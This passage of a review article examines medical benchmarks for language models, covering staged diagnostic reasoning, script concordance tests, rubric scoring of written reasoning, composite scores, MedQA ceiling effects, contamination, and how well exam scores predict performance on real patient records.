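Educators also sort reasoning by the type of inference. Abduction means forming a hypothesis that would explain the findings, deduction means working out what else should be true if the hypothesis is right, and induction means drawing a general rule from observations. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, a study of 77 models, Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026) sorted 150 questions into four groups, one for each type and one that combined abduction and deduction. Only OpenAI's o3 got more than half right in three of the four groups, and every model struggled with induction. But all 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, whose questions are about research abstracts, not patients. Many of the other questions came from a collection limited to those that fewer than half of earlier systems had answered correctly, so the low scores were partly a result of how the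 questions were chosen.

### Choosing what to do next

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and asked which examinations it would order next. Two physicians compared its plan with what the patient's doctors did. They judged the plan right in 87.5% of 136 cases, different but helpful in 11%, and unhelpful in 1.5%. This doesn't contradict the low ordering rates in simulated admissions, because here the model had the full case presentation and could propose any number of examinations.

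The team also tested o1-preview on five management vignettes, each followed by questions about the next steps in care. Its median score was 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 scored 42%, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 41%, and doctors with ordinary reference sources scored 34%. A lead this large is unlikely to be chance, even with five cases. Both studies used the same rubrics, but different physicians graded the answers, which may account for some of the gap.

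Models did much worse at planning when nobody told them what the problem was. On the laboratory reports in Med Evidence Bench, they identified most of the relevant findings but earned few of the points for recommending what to do next. Zhao and colleagues also scored the stages in between, which help to explain the drop. At one of these stages, calculation, models earned 39% of the points. A report may contain everything needed for FIB-4, an index of liver scarring based on age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count, but the model has to calculate the index without being asked.

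The models also earned 37% of the points for applying a guideline's rule to the patient, more than twice their share for matching the patient to the rule. This is surprising, because a rule has to be found before it can be applied. The matching score was probably lower because responses had to name a source at that stage. That requirement doesn't explain the low score for recommendations, although responses that followed international advice instead of Chinese guidelines may also have lost points.

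Different models led at different stages. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, was best at matching evidence but worst at noticing findings and making recommendations. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best recommendations but got only a quarter of the points for them. Scores also depended on the disease. The ten models scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on reports from patients with acute pancreatitis. They averaged 0.02 on reports that pointed to autoimmune disease, though there were only six of those.

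Zhao and colleagues add to the usual method by linking each criterion that makes a medical claim to the guideline or textbook passage that supports it. A reader who disagrees with a mark can check the passage, and when a guideline changes, the team can find the criteria that depend on it. Marking still requires judgement, though. Three physicians who graded a sample of answers agreed least about whether a model had applied the evidence properly, with individual kappa values (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.48 and 0.69.

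Emergency doctors also have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests these decisions with 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients seen in the emergency department of a large academic hospital between March 2022 and March 2024. The current version covers eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but Microsoft's small Phi-4 matched the recorded urgency score for 60% to 63% of patients, and the recorded decision to admit, discharge or transfer for 65% to 71%.

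The models erred mostly in one direction, and would have admitted many people who didn't need it. On a measure that combines several of these decisions, GPT-5.2 did well for 87.4% of the seriously ill patients but only 37.0% of those the hospital had sent home. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on had the best result for the second group, 51.7%. Admitting too many people is safer for the individual than the opposite mistake, but a department that followed this advice would soon run out of beds. Brodeur's emergency study couldn't have detected the problem, because every patient in it had been ill enough to admit.

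### Revising a judgement

After a doctor makes a first list of possible diagnoses, much of the work is revising it. A script concordance test measures this directly. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new finding, and asks how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). For the patient with upper abdominal pain, the hypothesis might be an inflamed gallbladder and the new finding a normal white cell count.

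Experienced doctors disagree about such questions, so the answer key comes from a panel of them. An answer usually earns credit in proportion to the number of panel members who chose it, with full marks for the most popular answer. If six of ten doctors chose −1, three chose 0 and one chose −2, those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. *Medmarks* includes a public set of 750 such questions.

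McCoy and colleagues assembled that set in 2025 from ten existing collections and compared ten models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarises the results. Models, including reasoning models, scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. They chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely. They became nearly certain after findings that should have changed the likelihood of a diagnosis only slightly, and they treated irrelevant findings as relevant.

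Mehandru and colleagues wrote similar questions from the real notes in their benchmark. There are 194 cases with 787 questions, and the findings within a case follow one another, so that a model has to keep adjusting the same list of up to five diagnoses. Two emergency physicians rated every step and a third settled their disagreements. The team measured agreement between model and physicians with a weighted form of kappa:

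weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to its size, so a rating of +1 against +2 counts as 0.25 and −2 against +2 counts as 1. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and Phi-4 scored 0.54. The two physicians who rated independently gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated with each other at 0.77, while the best model's rankings correlated with the physicians' consensus at 0.63. This suggests that models still revise their judgements somewhat worse than emergency physicians do.

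Some models seem to overreact more than others. With reasoning on, Claude 4.5 moved a diagnosis up or down 737 times, while GPT-5.2 did so only 323 times. Claude's ratings were also inconsistent with its rankings more often. Reasoning didn't always help, since GPT-5.2 updated its estimates about equally well with and without it.

Models did better when they could read a physician's explanation of each finding. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on put the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases without the explanations, and in 88.1% when it had all of them up to that point. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that models know the medicine but struggle to use it in sequence. The explanations may also have given hints, since one calls a diagnosis "the least likely". Seven of the eight models did better when the findings came one at a time than when they got all the findings at once, along with the five possible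 diagnoses. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that working step by step is the main difficulty.

Brodeur and colleagues found a more favourable result on a related task. They used five primary care cases in which 553 practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. The estimates from o1-preview were about as close to the reference values as GPT-4's, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more widely. Models can apparently do well at estimating probabilities, for which published figures exist, and worse at judging how much a stray finding matters.

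ASCENT reports the most alarming result about revision. In the main test, the model sees the physicians' earlier lists at every step. When Choi and colleagues replaced these with the model's own earlier answers, o3-mini's F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it recovered from none of 275 wrong answers. They attribute this to errors carrying forward, but their results also show a drop of 0.52 at the first scored step, where by the benchmark's definition there is no earlier list to replace. Unless this experiment numbers its steps differently, something else must have caused much of the fall, such as a change in the prompt or in how answers were matched. The experiment is worth repeating, but 0.10 shouldn't be read as the effect of an early mistake.

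### The final diagnosis

Rao and colleagues found that models did best on the final diagnosis, and nearly every model scored higher on it than on choosing examinations. By that point, a vignette contains all the evidence and nothing irrelevant.

The final diagnosis was the hardest decision on the emergency notes in ER-Reason. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on named the exact billing code for 39.9% of patients, and no model did better. This scoring is harsh because a code can distinguish between variants of a disease that a doctor would treat identically, and the hospital's choice of code may be arbitrary. Scoring answers by 530 broader categories instead raised the result only to 45.1%, so near-misses within a category explain little of the difficulty. The broader scoring would still count an answer as wrong if the recorded diagnosis was a symptom such as chest pain and the model named a disease.

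### Reasoning as written down

Some benchmarks score the explanation that comes with an answer, a method borrowed from medical schools, where teachers grade students' notes with a rubric. The IDEA rubric covers the case summary, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the explanation of the alternatives. Teachers who used IDEA agreed only moderately on scores, so medical educators revised it. In the study that introduced the revised version, R-IDEA, agreement between graders rose to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

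In Brodeur's study, o1-preview earned full marks on R-IDEA for 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. This is the paper's largest lead over attending physicians on a measure of reasoning, but probably the least informative. Jiang and colleagues point out that R-IDEA measures how well someone documents their reasoning. A language model fills in every part of a note without effort, while a tired doctor who has reached the right conclusion may leave parts out.

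Length alone can raise such scores. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, standard and detailed answers to the same cases, the score rose by about 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. Longer answers may be medically better, but they are also more likely to mention something on the list of criteria.

A total score can also hide serious omissions. In a study described by Jiang and colleagues, Ismail and colleagues wrote five hard scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety. Counting all criteria equally would have made these answers look good.

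A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. In another study in the same review, Afolabi and colleagues deleted the steps of models' explanations one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, and those changes improved it about as often as they made it worse. The study covered only three models and multiple-choice questions, and a step can be redundant without being false. Still, the result is a reason to treat scores for written reasoning as measures of the writing until there is evidence that they also measure how models reach their answers.

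Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found no rubric that covers every part of clinical reasoning over a long record, and drafted one in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. It scores seven areas from 1 to 5, including the handling of uncertainty and of time, and flags dangerous errors separately so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether two graders would give the same marks.

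### Five steps in one number

Rao and colleagues designed a single score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models for being good at every step. They plot a model's accuracy on a chart with five spokes, one for each kind of question, and join the points to form a five-sided shape. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a model that gets everything right.

The angle between neighbouring spokes is 72 degrees, so the triangle between two spokes with accuracies a and b has an area of ½ × a × b × sin 72°. The shape consists of five such triangles. In the division, the ½ and the sine cancel, which leaves

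score = (a×b + b×c + c×d + d×e + e×a) / 5

A model with the same accuracy in all five areas therefore scores the square of that accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.8 gives a score of 0.64. This explains most of the advantage the team claims for the method. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across the models, while the new scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, almost the same spread as the new scores. The new scores ranked the models almost as plain accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

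The score doesn't always reward balance either. A model that gets 0.8 in all five areas scores 0.64. A model that gets 1.0 in three areas and 0.5 in two has the same average, but it scores 0.65 if its two weak areas are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 if they aren't. The order of the spokes is arbitrary, so whether it beats the balanced model depends on how someone drew the chart. Reporting the five accuracies, or the lowest of them, would be simpler and more useful.

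### Why the studies disagree

| Step | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| First list of diagnoses | o1 succeeded for 67.1% of patients at triage, physicians for 50.0% and 55.3% (Brodeur and colleagues) | Models often failed more than 80% of the questions (Rao and colleagues) |
| Next steps | o1-preview proposed the right examinations in 87.5% of journal cases (Brodeur and colleagues) | Models earned 16% of the points for recommendations (Zhao and colleagues) |
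| Revising a judgement | o1-preview matched GPT-4 on probabilities, and clinicians varied more (Brodeur and colleagues) | Ten models overreacted to new findings (McCoy and colleagues) |
| Final diagnosis | Best of the five areas (Rao and colleagues) | At most 39.9% of exact codes right (Mehandru and colleagues) |
| Written reasoning | Full marks on 78 of 80 responses (Brodeur and colleagues) | At most 42% of critical criteria met (Ismail and colleagues) |

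Whether a study used real records or vignettes doesn't explain why some results were favourable and others weren't. Brodeur and colleagues got favourable results on both, while Rao's unfavourable results came from tidy vignettes and Mehandru's from real notes.

The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern either. The models with unfavourable results include GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are all newer than o1, released by OpenAI in December 2024. Within Rao's study, newer models usually beat older ones, but the team left optional reasoning settings off, so the newest ones may have been capable of more. On ASCENT, GPT-5.2 scored well below the older o3-mini, which suggests something besides medical ability affects that score.

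Credit for near-misses matters a great deal. On 143 of the journal cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was exactly right 52% of the time. The exact diagnosis was somewhere in its list 78.3% of the time, and with credit for very close or merely helpful suggestions the figure was 97.9%. These are the same answers to the same cases, and the spread of 46 points is wider than most of the gaps between studies. (Memory of the published cases probably played a small part, since accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before the end of the model's training data and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could be chance.)

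Studies seem to contradict each other about early diagnosis mostly because they mark lists differently. In Brodeur's emergency study, a list of five diagnoses succeeds if one is right, even if the other four are useless. On Rao's questions, a single wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong. A model that always covers the main possibilities but adds a doubtful one would score very well under Brodeur's rule and fail every time under Rao's.

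The two papers can both be right because Rao and colleagues compare a model's early answers with its own later ones, while Brodeur and colleagues compare a model with doctors. In the emergency study, o1 was also least accurate at triage, by more than 14 points, but it still beat the doctors there because they were even less accurate. The Rao, Choi, Mehandru and Zhao studies did not test doctors on the same questions under the same rules, so the models' low scores show which steps are hard for models but not that doctors do them better.

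McCoy's result is the hardest to dismiss because the marking gives credit for near-misses, and students, residents and attending physicians answered the same kind of question. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, but on Mehandru's emergency cases there is a smaller gap in the same direction between GPT-5.2 and physicians.

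## Does a high exam score predict good work on real records?

Models that do better on exams also tend to do better on real patient records, as long as the comparison includes weak models as well as strong ones. Exam scores are a much poorer guide among the strongest models, which are the ones a hospital would consider. Even so, a hospital choosing a model will mostly find exam scores to go by. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used data from real patient records.

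### Near the ceiling

In June 2026 researchers reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered 487 of 500 MedQA questions correctly (97.4%). A test can only rank models on questions that some get right and others get wrong, and with only 13 mistakes, there are few such questions. A model with a true accuracy of 97.4% could also easily score anywhere from 96% to 99% on 500 questions by chance, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from one whose true accuracy is a point higher or lower.

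The way researchers run the exam can also affect scores more than the difference between two strong models does. Zhou and colleagues reported a chance-corrected MedQA score of 89.8 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 92% of questions right, while Bedi and colleagues reported 86%. Zhou's team found R1 slightly ahead of o3-mini, but Bedi's found R1 six points behind.

Some MedQA questions also have no fair answer. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that many refer to an image missing from the dataset. They also cite the team behind Google's Med-Gemini medical models, which found ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the key. If, for illustration, the key were wrong for 3% of the questions, a model that knew all of medicine would score about 97%, and a model that scored 99% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes. Near the ceiling, a higher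 score may therefore not mean that a model is better at medicine, and it could even be a warning sign. Bedi and colleagues put the best reported MedQA score at about 99%, a figure they take from an online leaderboard.

MedQA can still separate weaker models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), six models answered 150 MedQA questions and scored from 55.0% (OpenBioLLM-8B) to 87.1% (MedGemma-27B). Both are medical models, so the exam would be useful to a hospital choosing among medical models.

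### BRIDGE and the figure of 92

In June 2026, news reports compared a score of 92 on medical exams with 44.8 on a benchmark called BRIDGE. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark's 87 tasks from 59 existing collections of hospital notes, case reports and online consultations in nine languages, and tested 95 models on them. The tasks mostly involve understanding and processing text, such as deciding whether one statement about a patient follows from another, picking out the symptoms in a note, or assigning billing codes.

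Each type of task has its own scoring rule. The table shows the best score any model reached on each type without solved examples in the prompt.

| Type of task | Main measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories, such as diagnoses | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding symptoms, diseases and other terms | F1 | 49.4 |
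| Judging how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Extracting events with their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in free text | ROUGE | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score badly. The overall score is the average over all 87 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at 44.8, and R1 and GPT-4o each scored 44.2.

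Both the press release and the news coverage misreported these figures. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where much of the team works, gives 92 and 44.8 as the scores of a single model, but R1 scored 92 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) went further and said that the best model "handled fewer than half" of the tasks. The score is an average of accuracies and overlap scores, and a model can earn partial marks on every task, so it doesn't show what share of the tasks the model handled.

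BRIDGE can't show whether models that do better on exams also do better on clinical text, because Wu and colleagues didn't give their models the exam. They took R1's score of 92 from another study, so only one model has both scores.

### The same models on both kinds of test

Three teams tested the same models on both MedQA and more realistic tasks, and published enough scores to calculate rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

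| Realistic test | Models compared | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| MultiCogEval's hospital task | All 36 with a score on it | 0.81 |
| MultiCogEval's hospital task | The 10 best on MedQA | 0.49 |
| MedHELM | 9 | 0.81 |
| MR-Bench | 19 small ones | 0.53 |

In MultiCogEval, a model that does badly on the exam nearly always does badly on admissions too. Among the models that took both tests, the three with the lowest MedQA scores all scored about 5 or less on the hospital task, while R1 came first on both. This is why the correlation over all 36 models is high. The ten best models are more alike, so chance affects their order more. With only ten models, their correlation of 0.49 is a rough estimate.

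o3-mini changed places most noticeably. It came second on MedQA, with a score of 87.7, and seventh on admissions, with 15.1. Llama3-70B came ninth on MedQA, with 63.7, and fourth on admissions, with 17.8. Anyone who picked between these two on exam scores would have expected o3-mini to win easily.

The hospital score combines diagnosis with ordering examinations, and the exam score seems to predict only diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues reported the two parts separately for six models. The six rank in almost the same order on end-point accuracy as on MedQA, except that Phi4-14B moves ahead of Llama3-70B. On examination recall, Llama3-70B ranks first and DeepSeek-V3, one of the two best on MedQA, ranks fourth. Six models is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because an exam question already includes the examination results, so the model doesn't have to order any. Zhou and colleagues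 don't report the two parts for o3-mini, so its low score may mean that it ordered few examinations, as it was prompted to, and not that it misdiagnosed more patients.

#### MR-Bench

Ren and colleagues made MR-Bench from 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions, 250 from each of four periods, so that a model can't do well just by learning the clinical habits of one period. It has two multiple-choice tasks with eight options per question, and several may be right. In the medication task, the model reads the diagnoses, the procedures, part of the prescription list and some of the notes, including the patient's allergies, and chooses the drugs missing from the list. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact badly with a right one. In the procedure task, the model chooses the procedures that the patient had, and the wrong options come from other patients' records.

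The answer key is what the hospital did, so a sensible alternative counts as a mistake. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 64.1% over the two tasks, and GPT-4o averaged 50.6%. Ren and colleagues gave both tests only to six of the 19 small models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the correlation of 0.53 is not evidence about the strongest models.

| Model | MedQA | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
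| Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 43.6% |
| BioMed-R1-8B | 76.9% | 39.7% |
| MedS3-8B | 68.4% | 43.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 59.7% | 26.9% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 56.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 46.2% | 37.1% |

Qwen3-8B, a general model, came first on both MedQA and MR-Bench. Med42-v2-8B was 15th of 19 models on MedQA but fourth on MR-Bench. The medical training that turned Gemma3-4B into MedGemma-4B raised its exam score by more than 13 points but lowered its MR-Bench score by 10, mostly on the procedures. Ren and colleagues suggest that medical models learn largely from exam questions and synthetic data, which don't resemble hospital records closely enough.

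That explanation fits MedGemma-4B better than it fits the rest. All nine medical models built on Llama scored higher than their base models on both MedQA and MR-Bench, some by a lot. But those base models had scored below 30% on MR-Bench, which left plenty of room to improve.

#### MedHELM

MedHELM covers a much wider range of work. Bedi and colleagues asked 29 clinicians to check a list of the tasks that health workers do, then assembled 37 benchmarks to cover it. The tasks include planning treatment, writing notes, messaging patients and routing referrals. Twelve of the 13 new benchmarks use patient records. MedHELM marks replies to questions with a fixed answer as right or wrong. A jury of three language models rates free-text replies for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

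Relying on language models as judges is risky because the score can depend on which model does the judging. Ren and colleagues had two models score the same answers to 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. GPT-4.1 gave the answers 24.7%, while its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, gave them 42.0%. A jury of three should be steadier than one judge. On 56 replies, Bedi's jury agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, though agreement was modest in both cases (0.47 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

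A model's overall result is its win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that it wins across the 37 benchmarks. R1 and o3-mini each won 66%, and o3-mini also scored highest on MedQA. GPT-4o was second on MedQA but fifth overall, with a win rate of 58%. The correlation of 0.81 is slightly inflated because the win rate includes MedQA.

The ranking by exam score can reverse on a single benchmark. GPT-4o mini had the lowest MedQA score of the nine models, 75%, but by far the highest score on EHRSHOT, which involves predicting future events from a patient's record. It scored 0.91, while R1 scored 0.22. The EHRSHOT scores are probably weak evidence of medical skill. If most patients don't have the event being predicted, a model that nearly always predicts "no" gets a high score without predicting anything useful.

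### Real records can still make exam questions

Using real records doesn't guarantee that a task resembles hospital work. *EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 960,067 questions about diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, generated from the coded tables of hospital databases, including MIMIC-IV. To create a question, a language model looks for a medical relation in a patient's record, such as that the patient had high blood sugar and received insulin. A program checks the relation against a medical knowledge base. If the relation passes, the language model proposes wrong answers, and a filter removes any that might also be right.

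In the team's example, the patient has had a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe to help with breathing) and has high blood sugar. The model must choose a treatment from magnesium sulfate, insulin, ceftriaxone and furosemide. Most medical students could answer this without seeing the patient's record. Checking against a knowledge base is a good way to catch relations that the language model made up, but it probably also removes decisions that depend on the details of one patient. Xie and colleagues take the consistent trends in their results as a sign that the benchmark is reliable. They may be right, but a reliable benchmark can still measure much the same thing as an exam.

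Benchmarks that test more than recall don't always give consistent results. The table shows four of the five models that appear in both BRIDGE and MedHELM.

| Model | BRIDGE, with five solved examples | MedHELM win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.3 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4 | 66% |

The order of these four is exactly reversed. (The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse than R1 and GPT-4o on both benchmarks, with 39.9 on BRIDGE without solved examples and a win rate of 30% on MedHELM.) The BRIDGE scores in the table are close together, and without the solved examples R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were practically tied, so part of the reversal comes from how much each model gains from examples. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4o. Still, nobody could say from these results which of the four is best with real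 clinical text. (Bedi and colleagues write that BRIDGE doesn't use real patient records. Wu and colleagues say that 68 of its 87 tasks come from hospital notes or case reports.)

Results for a medical version of Llama 3.1, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, conflict in a similar way. It scored 69.8% on MedQA, compared with 51.8% for the ordinary version. It also did better on MR-Bench (40.9% to 28.5%) but worse on BRIDGE (20.2 to 29.0). The most likely reason is the answer format. MR-Bench is multiple choice, like the exams, while BRIDGE requires answers in many different layouts, and Wu and colleagues found that several small and medical models often failed to give a valid answer. UltraMedical's BRIDGE score rose by more than half when the prompt included five solved examples.

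There is no single ranking of models on real records for an exam score to predict. A hospital that wants a model to extract medicines from notes needs to test models on that task, because neither the exam nor a broad average of other tasks is a good substitute.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model's training data may include a benchmark's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. MedQA is especially at risk because Jin and colleagues collected its questions from freely available websites and published them in 2020, years before companies trained the current models. A contaminated model can reproduce a memorized answer, which would raise its exam score without making it any better with patients.

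Hospital records are less likely than exam questions to leak into training data because researchers have to sign an agreement to get them. Contamination would therefore tend to widen the gap between scores on exams and scores on records. It could also change how models rank, since some companies may filter their training data more carefully than others.

Wu and colleagues looked for contamination in BRIDGE's tasks. They showed a model the first 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tokens of a test item and had it predict the next five tokens each time. They counted the item as possibly leaked if at least three of the five predictions matched the text exactly. Most tasks seemed uncontaminated.

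The method requires few resources and no access to the training data, but it detects only text that a model can reproduce verbatim. A model trained on a discussion or translation of a question could have learned the answer and still pass the check. The method can also raise false alarms, because stock phrases in medical notes are easy to predict.

Bedi and colleagues chose a more robust solution and kept 14 of their 37 benchmarks private. Developers submit a model, and the team runs it on its own secure system and publishes only the results. But outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes like the ones in MedQA.

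It is hard to say how much contamination has raised MedQA scores. The best hint is the small gap that Brodeur and colleagues found between older and newer journal cases, and chance could explain it.

A model can also become too well adapted to exams without any test questions leaking into its training data. Developers are free to train on most of MedQA's American questions, which are outside the test set. Wu and colleagues suspect that some medical models rely too heavily on such question sets and therefore generalise poorly. Zhou and colleagues' results for the medical model Meditron3-70B fit this suspicion, as it ranked fifth of the 36 models on MedQA but 16th on admissions.

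### Help from the answer options

An exam question also provides a list of answers that includes the right one. MultiCogEval tests how much a model depends on this with answer existence questions, half of which lack the right answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 78.3 on MedQA, but on the answer existence versions of those questions, GPT-4o got about 67% right and V3 about 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Their exam scores don't show that V3 is far worse at noticing when the right answer is missing.

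The reasoning models did better, with R1 getting about 77% of these questions right and o3-mini about 81%. The problem seems to persist, though, since removing the options in NPCBench also lowered the scores of models from late 2025 and 2026.

Among the four models, those that depend on the options don't do worst on admissions, even though admissions have no list of diseases to choose from.

| Model | MedQA | Answer existence (MedQA) | Admissions |
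|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 54.2 | 26.5 |
| o3-mini | 87.7 | 62.8 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 33.3 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3 | 5.2 | 19.4 |

o3-mini was the best of the four at noticing a missing answer and the worst on admissions. V3 was hardly better than guessing on the answer existence questions, but it came second on admissions, and it named the right disease for more than half of the patients without any options. Dependence on the options probably inflates exam scores, but it doesn't explain why these models change places. V3's trouble may be specific to this format, because naming a disease from a patient's results involves no list of tempting options.

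## Can scores at different levels be compared with one another?

Nearly every model scored lower at each successive level of MultiCogEval, and Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that models do worse as the thinking gets harder. That follows only if the kind of thinking is the main thing that changes between levels. The scoring rule, the settings, the medical content and the source of the right answers also change, and any of them alone could lower a score.

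### Accuracy against a product

The low and middle scores are accuracies, while full-path accuracy at the high level is accuracy multiplied by examination recall. End-point accuracy is closer to the low and middle scores because it also counts only right answers. The table lists it alongside the other scores for the six models that have one.

| Model | Low | Middle | High (end-point) | High (full-path) |
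|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 62.3 | 39.0 | 38.1 | 18.1 |
| Phi4-14B | 54.4 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemma2-27B | 52.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 10.6 |
| Average | 62.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 15.9 |

When models are scored on end-point accuracy, the scores no longer fall from the middle level to the high level. Three of the six models did better on real admissions than on reworked exam questions, DeepSeek-V3 by 11 points, and only Qwen2.5-72B lost more than a point. Multiplying by recall accounts for about 26 of the 47 points between the average low-level score and the average full-path score, and the other 21 remain unexplained.

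There is a good argument for scoring more than the diagnosis, since a hospital would want to know if a model skips examinations. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) call for benchmarks that assess reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs. But licensing exam questions have no equivalent of examination recall, so recall should be reported separately, not included in a score that readers will compare with exam results.

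### Worked examples, temperature and answer options

The models received five solved examples and ran at a temperature of 0 at the two lower levels, but received no examples and ran at a temperature of 0.8 in the hospital task.

Adding solved examples to a prompt can raise a model's score a lot or not at all. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models name patients' diagnoses from what the emergency department had recorded before admission. Five examples raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.28 to 0.40, largely because it then listed fewer diagnoses, but GPT-5.5's F1 stayed at 0.40. The wording of a prompt can matter even more. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same patient histories with two differently worded prompts. It got 45.1% of the diagnoses right with one prompt and 26.2% with the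 other. That difference of 18.9 points is about as large as the 21 points left to explain.

Temperature could raise or lower the score. Suppose, to simplify, that a model chooses between two diagnoses and gives the right one a 60% probability at temperature 1. It names that diagnosis every time at temperature 0 and about 62% of the time at 0.8. If it gives the wrong one 60% instead, it is never right at 0 and is right about 38% of the time at 0.8. The effect on the average depends on which case is more common. Zhou and colleagues checked that outputs at 0.8 were stable, and their three runs agreed closely, but runs can agree whether or not the setting changed the average.

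One difference favours the hospital task, where the models had to write a rationale before each choice. Most models answered the exam questions immediately, because the solved examples they were shown gave only a question and an answer.

The exam questions also come with answer options, which the admissions don't have. In *From Small to Large*, researchers gave twelve models the same exam questions with and without the options, and all twelve did significantly worse without them. The options also narrowed the gap between small and large models, which may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found that model size mattered more above the lowest level.

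Chance correction removes some of the advantage of having answer options, but how much of it depends on the questions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models lost an average of 14.1 points on MedMCQA when they had to answer without options. For a model that gets 70% right with four options, a loss of that size would leave 56%, which is four points below its chance-corrected score of 60%. The same models fell from 79.7% to 44.3% on a set of dermatology questions. If those questions have four options, the fall is still about 29 points after correction. The same formula therefore can't make scores on both sets comparable with scores on a task without options.

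### Different diseases

All 42 diseases at the high level appear in the exam questions, but many exam questions are about other diseases, drugs or basic science.

Changing the source of the cases can be enough to change a score. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to ask for the information they wanted in every case. Most averaged above 50% on cases made from MedQA and MedMCQA questions, while the average on published reports of real patients was below 35%. The task was the same for both kinds of case. (Doctors tend to publish reports about unusual patients, so some of that gap probably reflects rarer diseases.)

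The obvious remedy is to recalculate the exam scores using only questions about the 42 diseases, preferably only those that ask for the diagnosis, and to count each disease equally, as at the high level. Most of the work is already done, because the team has run a program to find the diseases in the questions, and recalculating the exam scores needs no patient data. Nobody has published how many questions would remain. If 300 did, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of five to six points, which is precise enough to measure a gap of 21 points.

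If the six models averaged about 42 on the remaining questions, content would account for the rest of the fall. The gap could also widen, because a disease had to have more than ten suitable admissions to be included, and exam questions about common diseases may be easier than the rest.

### Is a patient case a low-level question?

The claim that models get worse at higher cognitive levels also depends on the levels being labelled correctly. Many medical teachers would dispute Zhou's decision to put MedQA's vignettes at the lowest level.

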